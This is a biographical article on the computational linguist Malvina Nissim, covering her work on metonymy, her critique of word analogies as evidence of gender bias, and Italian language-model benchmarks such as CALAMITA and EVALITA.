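# Malvina Nissim: career and work in computational linguistics

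## Training, posts and early research on meaning

Malvina Nissim (born 1975) is an Italian computational linguist and Professor of Computational Linguistics and Society at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Computational linguistics, also called natural language processing (NLP), is the building and study of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. Much of the field now relies on language models, which learn from text to predict words. When Nissim started out, researchers typically trained a computer to make one narrow judgement about language at a time, using examples labelled by hand. Her later work includes a critique of using word analogies as evidence of bias, language models for Italian and Dutch, and research on how news reports assign blame.

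According to her curriculum vitae of April 2024, Nissim took a degree in linguistics at Pisa in 1998, then went to Pavia on a three-year scholarship from the Italian ministry of education. She received her doctorate in computational linguistics in 2002, after stays in Konstanz and Edinburgh. By then she already had a postdoctoral post at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, where she worked from 2001 to 2006. In 2006 she returned to Italy for a short postdoc at an institute of the CNR, the Italian research council, and became a tenured assistant professor at Bologna the same year.

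She left Bologna for Groningen in 2014, starting again as an assistant professor, and became an associate professor in 2017 and a full professor on 1 February 2020. According to the University of Groningen's *Malvina Nissim appointed Professor of Computational Linguistics and Society* (2020), the chair focuses especially on how applications of language technology influence society, and the job includes developing teaching on the subject. She still holds the chair; the university's staff page, *M. (Malvina) Nissim, Prof*, lists work from 2026 and no later post.

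### "The roof" or "its roof"

Nissim's doctoral thesis, *Bridging definites and possessives* (2001), dealt with what leads speakers to choose between the definite article and a possessive. In the sentence "They bought an old house, but the roof leaked," nobody has mentioned a roof before, yet the listener knows which roof the speaker means, because houses have roofs. Linguists call this kind of backward reference bridging. The speaker could also have used the possessive and said "its roof".

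In a later book chapter, *Lexical Information and Choice of Determiners*, Nissim (2004) studied the choice between "its" and "the" in English and found that the meaning of the following noun and the structure of the surrounding discourse both affect it. Because grammar alone does not determine the choice, a program that writes English needs some knowledge of how things are related, such as that a roof is part of a house, and some record of the discourse so far.

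### Metonymy as a classification problem

At Edinburgh, Nissim began a long collaboration with Katja Markert on metonymy, the use of a name for something related to the thing it names. "Paris" means the city in a weather report but the French government in a story about a treaty. "BMW" can mean the company, its shares when BMW slips by four pence, or a car when somebody's BMW races at Le Mans. A program that answers questions or translates has to distinguish these meanings, and dictionaries are little help because they do not normally list the figurative uses of names.

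In principle, the number of possible metonymies is unlimited. Nissim and Markert, in *Syntactic Features and Word Similarity for Supervised Metonymy Resolution* (2003), quote a flight attendant who said "Ask seat 19 whether he wants to swap", a usage that a program could not learn to interpret from a list of earlier examples. Most metonymies are far more regular. Almost any country name can stand for the country's government or its football team, and a program can learn a pattern that recurs across a whole class of names.

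To learn it, the program needs a corpus (a collection of real texts or speech) that people have annotated, or labelled, following written guidelines. Markert and Nissim (2002) built one with 2,000 annotated location names. They showed that identifying metonymies reliably took trained annotators and explicit rules, not just intuition. Their scheme separated literal uses from several metonymic patterns, including place-for-people (a government, a team, a population), place-for-event ("Vietnam" for the war) and place-for-product ("Bordeaux" for the wine). It also had one category for unconventional cases and another for mixed ones, where a single mention has both a literal and a metonymic meaning.

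For the 2003 experiments, Nissim and Markert drew 1,000 occurrences of country names at random from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. Each labelled all of them independently, and they agreed on 95% of cases. Because most names are literal, two annotators would often agree by chance, so they also reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Their kappa was 0.88. After they removed disagreements and irrelevant cases such as a "Professor Greenland", 925 examples remained. Of these, 737 (79.7%) were literal, 161 (17.4%) were place-for-people and only nine were unconventional. This last figure justified the work that followed, because if unconventional uses like seat 19 are that rare, a program can choose from a fixed list of readings and still be right nearly all the time.

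In *Metonymy Resolution as a Classification Task*, Markert and Nissim (2002) treated metonymy as a classification problem. The nearest existing problem was word sense disambiguation, where a program learns from labelled examples of one word and then picks the sense of that word in new sentences. Markert and Nissim instead trained on a class of words, so an example in which "Pakistan" means a cricket team can help with "England", even if "England" never appears in the training data.

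The 2003 system used very little of each sentence. It kept the grammatical role of the country name and the word the name depends on, and threw the rest away, so that "Pakistan had won the World Cup" became "subject of *win*". For each such clue the program computed a score from the training examples:

log [ P(reading given the clue) / P(any other reading given the clue) ]

The program ranked the clues by score and applied the strongest one that matched. It was right 90.2% of the time when a clue matched, but only 63.1% of names had a match. The others got the default reading, literal, and the program found just 18.6% of the non-literal uses. For example, if the training data had "subject of *win*" but not "subject of *lose*", the program had no matching clue for a sentence about Scotland losing a semi-final.

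Nissim and Markert tried two fixes. One used an automatically built thesaurus to replace an unseen word with a similar one that did occur in training. The closest neighbour of "lose" was "win", which made the Scotland sentence solvable. The other ignored the governing word and used only the grammatical role. This worked well for subjects, since 65 of the 92 active subjects in the corpus were non-literal, usually because a country's name stood for its government or a team. The best system used the role alone for subjects and the thesaurus for everything else. It reached 87.0% accuracy, against 79.7% for a baseline that labels every name literal, and found 51.0% of the non-literal uses.

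The method removed about a third of the baseline's errors but still missed half of the metonymies. These figures relied on grammatical relations that people had marked by hand. With an automatic parser, accuracy fell to 83.0%, a more realistic figure for anyone who wanted to run the system on new text.

### SemEval-2007

Markert and Nissim organised a shared task because a single team's result on its own data is weak evidence of how hard a problem is. In a shared task, many teams tackle the same problem on the same data, and the organisers score them all in the same way. Theirs was part of SemEval-2007, a workshop for evaluating systems that analyse meaning, and was the first shared task on figurative language. *SemEval-2007 Task 08* (Markert and Nissim, 2007) reports that teams received country and company names in passages of up to four sentences. There were 925 country names for training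 and 908 for testing, and 1,090 company names for training and 842 for testing. Kappa on the training data was 0.88 for countries and 0.89 for companies.

Systems could attempt the task at three levels. At the coarse level they decided only whether a name was literal, at the medium level they separated literal, metonymic and mixed uses, and at the fine level they identified the particular pattern. Five teams entered the country task, and three of them also entered the company task. Two years later, Markert and Nissim (2009) re-examined the results in *Data and models for metonymy resolution* and added a baseline that was harder to beat. This one-line rule labels every grammatical subject non-literal and everything else literal. At the fine level, it assigns subjects the most common metonymic pattern.

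| Accuracy (%) | Countries, coarse | Countries, fine | Companies, coarse | Companies, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always literal | 79.4 | 79.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Subjects non-literal | 83.4 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 68.8 |
| Weakest entry | 75.4 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Best entry | 85.2 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

A team from the universities of Budapest and Szeged had the best entry throughout. Two of the five country systems did worse than a program that always answers "literal"; both relied mainly on shallow clues such as neighbouring words. On the coarse country task, Markert and Nissim found no system significantly better than the subject rule, which just checks whether the name is the subject. Years of work on metonymy had added very little to that check for the simplest version of the question. The more elaborate systems were more useful at the fine level, where the Hungarian entry significantly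 beat every baseline.

Overall accuracy also hides how poorly the systems did on non-literal names, which were the point of the task. Of the 908 country names in the test set, the three best systems all got 675 right, but only 42 of those were non-literal. No system got another 57 right, and 53 of those were non-literal. Markert and Nissim attributed this mainly to scarce data. They had sampled names at their natural frequency, so some patterns had almost no training examples. The country training set had three place-for-event cases and no place-for-product cases. Natural sampling represents the language fairly but gives a program too few examples of rare patterns to learn from, so they suggested that a future corpus should over-represent those patterns.

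Markert and Nissim also tested the traditional approach, which detected metonymy by looking for a clash in literal meaning. Companies cannot literally slip, for example, so "BMW slipped" must mean something else. They asked native speakers to mark such clashes between verbs and their subjects or objects, then calculated how well a program would do if it had those human judgements. It would have scored 84.9% on countries and 73.9% on companies, no significant improvement on the subject rule. An automatic clash detector would presumably do worse than people, so this is fairly strong evidence that looking for clashes is not enough to detect metonymy. The approach was also limited because earlier researchers had mostly defined clashes for subjects and direct objects, and only about 15% of the country names were either.

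### Old information, gene names and fixed phrases

Besides metonymy, Nissim worked at Edinburgh on several other problems, including one close to the thesis, information status, which is whether a speaker presents something as already known to the listener or as new. Bridging makes this distinction harder to draw. When a speaker has just mentioned a house, its roof is new to the conversation but expected. Nissim (2025), in *Publications*, lists a 2004 annotation scheme for information status in dialogue, written with Shipra Dingare, Jean Carletta and Mark Steedman, and a 2006 paper of her own on learning the distinction automatically. As with metonymy, a scheme for human annotators came first, followed by a program that learned from their labels. Work on the dialogue annotation continued, and in 2009 Nissim and colleagues released annotations for Switchboard, a well-known corpus of American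 telephone conversations.

In a collaboration with Stanford, Nissim worked on finding the names of genes and proteins in biomedical writing. This is a form of named entity recognition, the automatic spotting and labelling of names. It is hard in biology because new names appear all the time, some look like ordinary words, and it is often unclear where a name begins or ends. Nissim published on the problem in 2004 and 2005 with Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and others. In one of these papers, they used results from two evaluations to examine the evaluations as well as the system. In a 2006 paper with Beatrice Alex and Claire Grover, she looked at how annotation affects a program that tags proteins. Nissim also co-led two projects under the Edinburgh-Stanford Link between 2002 and 2005. Scottish Enterprise, a development agency, funded them with roughly £170,000 and £75,000.

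At Bologna, Nissim turned to Italian and worked on multiword expressions, which are groups of words that behave as a unit, such as *carta di credito* ("credit card"). These are hard for computers to identify because they are only partly fixed. In the plural, *carte di credito*, only the first noun changes. A program that searches for the exact singular form will miss the plural, while one that allows any change will also collect phrases that are not units. With Andrea Zaninello, Nissim built lexical resources for these expressions (2010), studied their morphology (2011) and modelled their internal variation through patterns (2013). Work with Sara Castagnoli and Francesca Masini in 2014 refined a way of extracting them from corpora by sequences of word classes, such as noun, preposition, noun. The collaboration continued after Nissim moved to Groningen, and in 2020 the group published a dataset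 of Italian multiword expressions drawn from written corpora.

### Groningen

In the Netherlands, Nissim took on more organisational work. In 2018 she was general chair of *SEM, an international conference on computational semantics, in New Orleans. She coordinates the Humane AI Group RUG at Groningen and sits on the advisory board of the university's Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI. According to the group's page, her research aims include "Language Technology for Everyone" and a larger role for society in developing the technology. Her larger grants from these years include a share in HAICu, a €10 million Dutch project on AI and cultural heritage that runs from 2023 to 2028.

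Students also took part in the research. In *Publications by type*, Nissim records that Groningen teams including her had the best system in the PAN author-profiling competition in both 2016 and 2017. Author profiling means inferring traits such as age or gender from the way a person writes. She chose the related field of author analysis for a nine-minute lecture in the university's Lecturer of the Year election.

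Sources disagree about when Nissim won the Lecturer of the Year award. *How human prejudices sneak their way into computer programmes* (te Winkel, 2022), a university profile, gives 2017. Nissim calls herself the 2016 Lecturer of the Year, but the list of prizes in the same document has "2017, 2016" beside two awards, one from the whole university and one from the Faculty of Arts. Her website associates the lecture with the 2016 election. She most likely won the faculty award in 2016 and the university-wide award, for the 2016 edition, in 2017.

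## The critique of word analogies as evidence of bias

At Groningen in 2019, Nissim worked with Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot to challenge some of the best-known evidence that language systems absorb social prejudice. This evidence consisted of analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", which researchers had obtained by doing arithmetic on word vectors. *Fair is Better than Sensational* appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in revised form in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2020. Its main objection was that the usual software cannot give the unbiased answer, because it excludes every word in the question.

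### How an analogy query works

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The embeddings at the centre of this dispute were learned from Google News articles and have 300 numbers for each of three million English words and phrases. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the words are unrelated. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports that "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77 in the Google News embeddings, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs.

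Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced analogies in 2013 as a test of whether an embedding is any good. Given "A is to B as C is to X", the program goes through the vocabulary and chooses the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, C) − cos(x, A) + cos(x, B)

For "man is to king as woman is to X", the analogy method favours a word that is close to "woman" and "king" but far from "man". The usual result, "queen", made the method famous.

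*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used the same arithmetic to expose gender stereotypes. Chang's page for the paper lists it among the ten most cited at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of its authors also presented the he/she analogies to general readers in a Social Media Collective post, *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016). By 2019, biased analogies had appeared in *Nature* and in the opening speech of the field's main conference.

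### The excluded answer

Mikolov's original code, the popular gensim library and the code from Bolukbasi and colleagues all exclude A, B and C from the possible answers. For a question about capitals or plurals this does little harm, since the right answer is nearly always a fourth word. For a question about bias it matters a great deal. Suppose the query is "man is to doctor as woman is to X" and the embedding has these cosines, which are invented to show the arithmetic:

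| Candidate | With "woman" | With "man" | With "doctor" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.25 − 0.30 + 1.00 = 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 − 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.85 |

"Doctor" scores higher than "nurse", but the code excludes it from the possible answers and returns "nurse". Anyone who then reads "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" will assume that "nurse" scored higher.

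Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return any word, including those in the question, and ran both versions on Mikolov's factual test questions. Average accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.21. A rival formula by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, which multiplies and divides the cosines instead of adding and subtracting them, fell from 0.73 to 0.45. Most of the new errors repeated B, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", so much of the method's apparent accuracy had come from excluding the nearest wrong answer. In the preprint's breakdown by question type, accuracy on plurals fell from 86.0% to 4.7%, while accuracy on nationality adjectives fell less, from 89.9% to 73.8%.

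The rule can also exclude a correct answer. Singapore is both a city and a country, and the past tense of "split" is "split". With the rule off, the program got both right.

The next table compares answers to three well-known bias queries on the Google News embedding. The multiplicative formula gave the same answers as the standard one. The last two columns use a different formula, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, first with their settings and then without restrictions.

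| Query | Standard, input words excluded | Standard, any word allowed | Bolukbasi, original settings | Bolukbasi, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : X | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor :: she : X | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : X | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

The most quoted version of the analogy, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", does not hold even when the input words are excluded as answers. "Man" and "woman" give "gynecologist", while "he" and "she" give "nurse". It is also unclear whether "gynecologist" should count as a biased answer. The word could be close to "woman" because the patients are women, which would not indicate the gender of the doctors.

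### Thresholds and vocabulary

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that the standard formula had problems, and for most of their work they used another. It scores a pair of words B and X by

cos(A − C, B − X) if ‖B − X‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The first part measures whether the step from B to X runs parallel to the step from A to C, for instance from "he" to "she". The threshold δ keeps the two words reasonably close in meaning. They set it to 1, which for arrows of equal length means a cosine of at least 0.5. The researcher supplies only "he" and "she" and the program finds the other two words, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a word such as "doctor" to test. Nissim and colleagues grant that this leaves less room for the researcher's own expectations, but they also point out that the homemaker analogy in the title came from the standard formula.

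But someone still has to choose δ, and there are no correct answers to tune it against. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent words, which left out "gynecologist" (number 51,839) and "computer programmer" (number 57,255). Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for "man is to doctor as woman is to X":

| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words or all |
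|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

With the 50,000-word vocabulary, raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the same embedding appear sexist rather than harmless.

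The choice of words in the query matters just as much. In the preprint, "homemaker" is the second answer for "computer programmer", after "computer programmer" itself. When the query uses "programmer" instead, "homemaker" drops to position 165, and with "coder" it drops to 13,374. If the embedding generally associated women in computing with homemaking, near-synonyms should show the same pattern.

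### The reversed query

In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini, Lim and colleagues extended the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues to race and religion. They trained embeddings on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users and reported analogies as evidence of bias. For the first version of the paper, they meant to run the query "black is to criminal as caucasian is to X", but they accidentally ran "caucasian is to criminal as black is to X" and picked "police" as the answer. Interpreted like their other analogies, that result links white people with crime and black people with the police, the opposite of what they reported. They confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues and fixed it in the second version, though the title still has the old analogy.

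The wrong question produced an answer just as convincing as the right one would have. This was possible because the researchers chose from a list of top answers, and a list of ten words about race from Reddit will usually contain something offensive.

In the second version, Manzini and colleagues added two checks. They trained five embeddings on the same data and kept only analogies that appeared in all five. They also ran each analogy backwards and dropped it if the original word was not among the top ten results. These checks guard against chance results of training, but they don't address the exclusion of input words, and the top-ten requirement is lenient.

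Nissim and colleagues reran the six published examples on the same embeddings with every word allowed as an answer. In five of them, the input word B ranked above the reported answer. For "muslim is to regressive as christian is to X", the reported "conservative" ranked about ninth, behind "progressive" and "liberal". But "terrorist" was near the top for "jew is to journalist as muslim is to X", with an average position of 1.6. The third version of the paper used six new analogies, and Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of them with any of the three formulas. One reported answer, "warzone", had an average position of 7,172.

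Nissim and colleagues ask for something modest in response: anyone who reports the tenth answer should print the nine above it.

### Whether "doctor" clears the embedding

The fact that an unrestricted search returns "doctor" does not show that the Google News embedding is unbiased. The same search returns "king" for the queen analogy, with "queen" second, and nobody takes this as evidence that the embedding fails to distinguish kings from queens.

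The formula strongly favours B because B has a cosine of 1 with itself. For another word to score higher, its lean towards C rather than A must exceed B's lean by more than 1 minus its cosine with B. In the invented example, "nurse" leans towards "woman" by 0.25 (0.45 − 0.20), while "doctor" leans towards "man" by 0.05. The difference is 0.30, but "nurse" needed more than 0.40, so the query returns "doctor" even though these numbers clearly associate nursing with women. Unrestricted queries are therefore poor at detecting bias and restricted ones are poor at demonstrating it, largely because neither shows the size of the lean.

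The fuller lists in the preprint also look gendered. For "man is to doctor as woman is to X", "doctor" comes first, but the top ten also include "nurse", "pediatrician", "nurse practitioner" and "midwife". When "man" and "woman" are swapped, "doctor" is again first, but the list also includes "surgeon", "cardiologist", "neurologist" and "neurosurgeon".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on the exclusion rule. They measured where occupations fall on a line from "she" to "he", with "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. The positions correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes. A second embedding, built by another method from other text, ordered the occupations in much the same way (a correlation of 0.81). They then removed the gender component from words that ought to be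 neutral and repeated the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X". The answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The rule excluded "doctor" both times, so it cannot be the whole explanation for "nurse", and gender information in the embedding must also have contributed.

Nissim and colleagues state in both versions of their paper that embeddings encode human biases and that the field should take this seriously. But they argue that analogies measure those biases badly, and may hide some while exaggerating others. The evidence for this narrower claim is strong, because analogy results can change with a vocabulary cutoff or a near-synonym, which makes them unreliable as measurements.

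### From preprint to journal

The preprint made its case more aggressively than the journal version. It said that some of the most widely used biased analogies were "not supported by the data", called the unrestricted setting "fair", and had a section titled "Let women be doctors". The journal version drops all three. It calls the settings constrained and unconstrained, and its abstract says only that choices of implementation and wording "might have yielded a distorted picture" of bias. This position is more defensible, because the unconstrained setting also returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to X".

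The revision also made substantive corrections. The preprint said that δ excludes words too similar to B, which would push the program past harmless answers towards biased ones, but the inequality actually excludes words too far from it. The confusion may have come from the appendix by Bolukbasi and colleagues, where one sentence says they want words that are "not semantically similar". The preprint was also presented as the first work to report unrestricted analogies, whereas the journal version credits Tal Linzen and Natalie Schluter with finding a similar drop in accuracy earlier.

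Bolukbasi and colleagues openly state in their appendix that the standard method excludes the input word, because the closest word is often the input word itself. In the journal version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that several papers mention the restriction, but maintain that few people in the field, and even fewer outside it, knew about it. Reactions to the preprint had convinced them of this.

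### Replies and later work

Some of the criticised researchers engaged with the critique directly. In the journal version, Nissim and her co-authors thank Thomas Manzini, Kai-Wei Chang and Adam Kalai for exchanging ideas, and describe the opinions in the paper as their own.

Other researchers doubted analogies for different reasons. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who called analogies "party tricks", argued in 2019 that removing a gender direction from an embedding leaves much of the bias in place, because words with similar stereotypes still cluster together. Manzini and colleagues found the same clustering after trying to remove racial and religious bias.

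Zhang and colleagues cited the critique in 2020 and extended it. They showed that when A and C are very similar in "A is to B as C is to X", subtracting one and adding the other nearly cancels out, so the answer has to be a word close to B. For example, "man is to apple as woman is to X" gives "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. They explained "homemaker" in the same way, since its cosine with "computer programmer" is 0.50, well above the random average. But similarity only explains why "homemaker" is among the candidates. If other words are even closer to "computer programmer", something else must explain why "homemaker" ranks first.

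Zhang and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the occupation scores, which were the stronger part of the case made by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They computed similar scores with ten gendered pairs, including she/he, woman/man and gal/guy. Only about a quarter of 320 professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs. With she/he, "surgeon" scored as male and "surgeons" as female. They conclude that existing measures cannot reliably detect bias in embeddings, not that embeddings are free of it.

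Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst found evidence that some of the bias is real when they compared embeddings with the text they were trained on in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019). On average, a standard training method did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did so for words that already carried a gender stereotype. They also proved that the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares a word's average cosine similarity to one set of words with its average similarity to another, systematically overestimates bias.

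WEAT has nonetheless remained in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), which presents a software package for measuring and reducing bias, calls it the most famous embedding-based measure. The package also includes measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to words or sentences, and others that detect stereotypes in the text it generates. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes a geometric correction before running the test, because embeddings tend to bunch together in a few directions. Nine years after WEAT appeared, researchers were still working out how much of its score comes from the shape of the embedding, a concern close to the one Nissim and colleagues had raised about analogies.

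### Gender bias in BERT

Analogy queries were already going out of use by 2020 because newer language models, such as Google's BERT (2018), represent a word differently in each sentence. A word therefore has no single list of numbers to add and subtract. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), Marion Bartl, Nissim and Albert Gatt instead used BERT's predictions in English and German to measure its gender bias.

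Bartl and colleagues built simple sentences that paired a word for a person, such as "she" or "my brother", with a job title. They hid the person word and recorded the probability that BERT gave it, then hid the job title as well and recorded the probability again. Comparing the two shows how much a particular job makes "she" more or less likely, after allowing for how common "she" is in general. They then compared the results with workforce statistics. Nissim and colleagues had praised earlier work on embeddings for making the same comparison. Bartl and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training BERT further on text in which they had swapped gendered words.

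The method worked for English but not for German, where most job titles mark gender. A male teacher is a *Lehrer* and a female teacher is a *Lehrerin*. A model that associates "she" with *Lehrerin* is following German grammar, and the test could not distinguish that from a stereotype about teachers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) cites the study, although the models tested in the study are now several generations old.

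## Models and shared evaluations for Italian and Dutch

The BERT test by Bartl, Nissim and Gatt worked for English but failed for German, which is a common pattern. Researchers design most language models and tests around English, then adapt them to other languages. Italian made up less than 0.1% of the training data of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, as Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*. The usual way to test such a model in Italian is to translate an English test. Translation can introduce errors and unnatural Italian, and it doesn't change the content, so a translated American exam still tests what American schools teach.

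### EVALITA and the Italian association

Italian had its own evaluations long before large language models. EVALITA is a campaign of shared tasks for Italian language and speech technology, held every two years. The Italian Association for Computational Linguistics (AILC) promotes it, and researchers in the field propose the tasks. Nissim organised the 2016 edition with Pierpaolo Basile, Francesco Cutugno, Viviana Patti and Rachele Sprugnoli. She has also competed in EVALITA. In 2016, for example, she and Barbara Plank entered the task of labelling parts of speech in Italian tweets.

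According to her curriculum vitae, Nissim was general chair of the association's annual conference, CLiC-it, in Rome in 2017, and members elected her to the board in 2018 and again in 2021. She was still on the association's steering board in December 2025.

Nissim co-organised SENTIPOLC, an EVALITA task on sentiment in Italian tweets, in 2014 and 2016. Systems had to identify a tweet's polarity, meaning whether it was positive or negative. Valerio Basile and Patti worked on both editions. In 2018 Nissim and Felice Dell'Orletta ran GxG, where systems predicted an author's gender across different types of text. Crossing text types makes the task harder and more informative, because a program trained and tested only on tweets can succeed by learning what men and women happen to tweet about, which may not help with other kinds of writing. A Dutch version followed in 2019.

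In 2017 Nissim and six colleagues published "Sharing is caring", a piece on the future of shared tasks, in *Computational Linguistics*. She later helped to found a new Italian benchmark, which its organisers decided not to run as a competition for first place.

### CALAMITA

That benchmark is CALAMITA, short for "Challenge the Abilities of Language Models in Italian" and also the Italian word for "magnet". Attanasio, Basile and colleagues (2024) explain that EVALITA had concentrated on classification, and teams built systems for one task at a time. A large language model can attempt many tasks that nobody trained it for, so testing it requires a much wider range of questions.

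Nissim chaired the project with Danilo Croce, Patti and Pierpaolo Basile. They asked for short proposals and accepted 22 of 26. The main condition was that the data be originally Italian. Proposals also had to be feasible and make conceptual sense, but they did not have to be useful or new. More than 80 people from 31 institutions took part, including journalists and publishers.

Each group then supplied a report, a dataset and a short form giving the prompt, the correct answers and the scoring method. A team of seven, mostly students, turned the forms into working tests and ran them on the Leonardo supercomputer. This let people with no experience of evaluating models contribute a task, and kept the conditions the same for everyone. The groups checked the first results for mistakes, and the team ran the tests again. Later, the groups analysed the errors in the models' answers.

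For multiple-choice questions, the model does not write anything. The program calculates how probable the model finds each answer and picks the one with the highest value of

log P(answer given the question) / length of the answer

Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more words. For open questions, the model writes a response and a program compares it with a reference. This is less reliable because the program first has to find the answer in the response. The team also left out the formatting that chat models expect, unless a group asked for it, so some scores may understate what the models could do.

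Nissim and colleagues published results for four models in December 2025. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two were ANITA, a Llama model with extra training on Italian instructions, and Minerva, which its developers trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English. All four date from 2024, and much stronger models have come out since.

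| Accuracy (%), published December 2025 | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | ANITA 8B | Minerva 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector exam questions (Mult-IT) | 81.2 | 66.2 | 62.8 | 50.2 |
| Driving theory, true or false | 84.3 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 51.5 |
| School tests, Italian | 89 | 71 | 71 | 38 |
| School tests, mathematics | 72 | 51 | 47 | 34 |
| Database queries from Italian questions | 45.6 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 4.0 |

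Accuracy on the driving questions can be a poor guide to practical competence. The real Italian theory test has 30 questions and allows three mistakes. At 84% accuracy, the largest model averaged nearly five mistakes per test and passed only 272 of 1,000 simulated exams, while Llama 8B passed five.

Mult-IT is the largest of the tests, with more than 110,000 questions that people wrote in Italian. Matteo Rinaldi, Nissim and others took 1,692 of them from a publisher of preparation material for university entrance and public competitions, and the rest from a website where people practise for public-sector jobs. The questions therefore cover what Italian institutions expect people to know, which no translated test does. There are also enough of them to compare the models' mistakes. No model gave the right answer to any of 9,413 questions. On another 5,644, the two Italian models gave the same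 answer and both Llama models gave different ones, but the Italian models were right on only 824. If training on Italian had given them knowledge that the Llama models lacked, they should have got more of these questions right.

Nissim and colleagues argue that new datasets avoid the risk that a model has already seen the questions in training. That is doubtful for Mult-IT, because most of its questions were already on a public website, so high scores could partly reflect memorisation. For later rounds, the organisers asked each group for a second, private set of questions, so that a gap between public and private scores would reveal this. The first of these rounds ran from November 2025 to February 2026.

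The largest model did best on almost everything, while training on Italian brought little visible benefit. Llama 8B beat ANITA in six of the eight categories of ability, including linguistic knowledge. But ANITA's developers had used instructions translated from English by machine translation, which CALAMITA rules out for its tests, so the comparison shows little about the value of good Italian data. Minerva is a better test of that, and it did badly at most things, although it had probably trained on far more Italian than Llama. Its total training data was about one fifteenth the size of Llama's, so the amount of text in all languages seems to have mattered more. Minerva did beat Llama 8B at answering crossword clues and, by most measures, at translating into Italian.

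Combining such different tests into one score is difficult. Besides plain averages, Nissim and colleagues rescaled each result as

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

so that the best model on a task gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This depends heavily on which models are in the comparison. In a task on telling similar actions apart, Minerva scored 0.27, Llama 8B and ANITA 0.43, and Llama 70B 0.58. The two middle models get about 0.52 after rescaling, but without Minerva they would get 0.

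In GATTINA, one of the tasks that Nissim helped to create, models write headlines for science news. It uses about 30,000 articles from the news agency ANSA and the magazine *Galileo*. Two professional journalists reviewed a sample of the output and preferred a few of the models' headlines to the published ones. They also found headlines with invented claims, including one about the "true cause" of the spread of the coronavirus. Llama 8B and Minerva started about 90% of their headlines with a key phrase and a colon, a pattern that newsrooms use less often.

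### Rebuses and crosswords

Word games test several abilities at once and are hard to translate, so a test for Italian has to use Italian games. In an Italian rebus, the solver names the things in a picture, combines the names with printed letters and then divides the result into new words. Gabriele Sarti, Tommaso Caselli, Arianna Bisazza and Nissim replaced the pictures with crossword-style clues. In one example, the answers are *re* ("king"), *arco* ("arch") and *ante* ("wardrobe doors"). Combined with the printed letters, they give P-re-LEV-arco-NT-ante, which divides into *prelevar contante* ("withdraw cash").

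Llama 70B solved all three clues and then answered *per levar antenne*, "for removing antennas", which sounds like Italian but does not use the same letters. Even when the prompt gave the word lengths, the model got only about a third of the clue words and 1% of the complete solutions right. The other three models solved none. *Non Verbis, Sed Rebus* (Sarti, Caselli and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o also did poorly. Training a model on rebuses seemed to help, but most of the gain came from memorising.

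At EVALITA 2026, Nissim organised the first shared task on solving crosswords with Cristiano Ciaccio, Sarti, Alessio Miaschi and Dell'Orletta. That edition had ten tasks and 54 teams from 13 countries, according to *EVALITA 2026* (Cutugno, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026). *Cruciverb-IT at EVALITA 2026* (Ciaccio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 410,000 clues with their answers. Some clues depend on double meanings. For example, *Producono con procedimenti lenti* looks like "they produce with slow procedures", but *lenti* also means "lenses", and the answer is *ottici*, "opticians".

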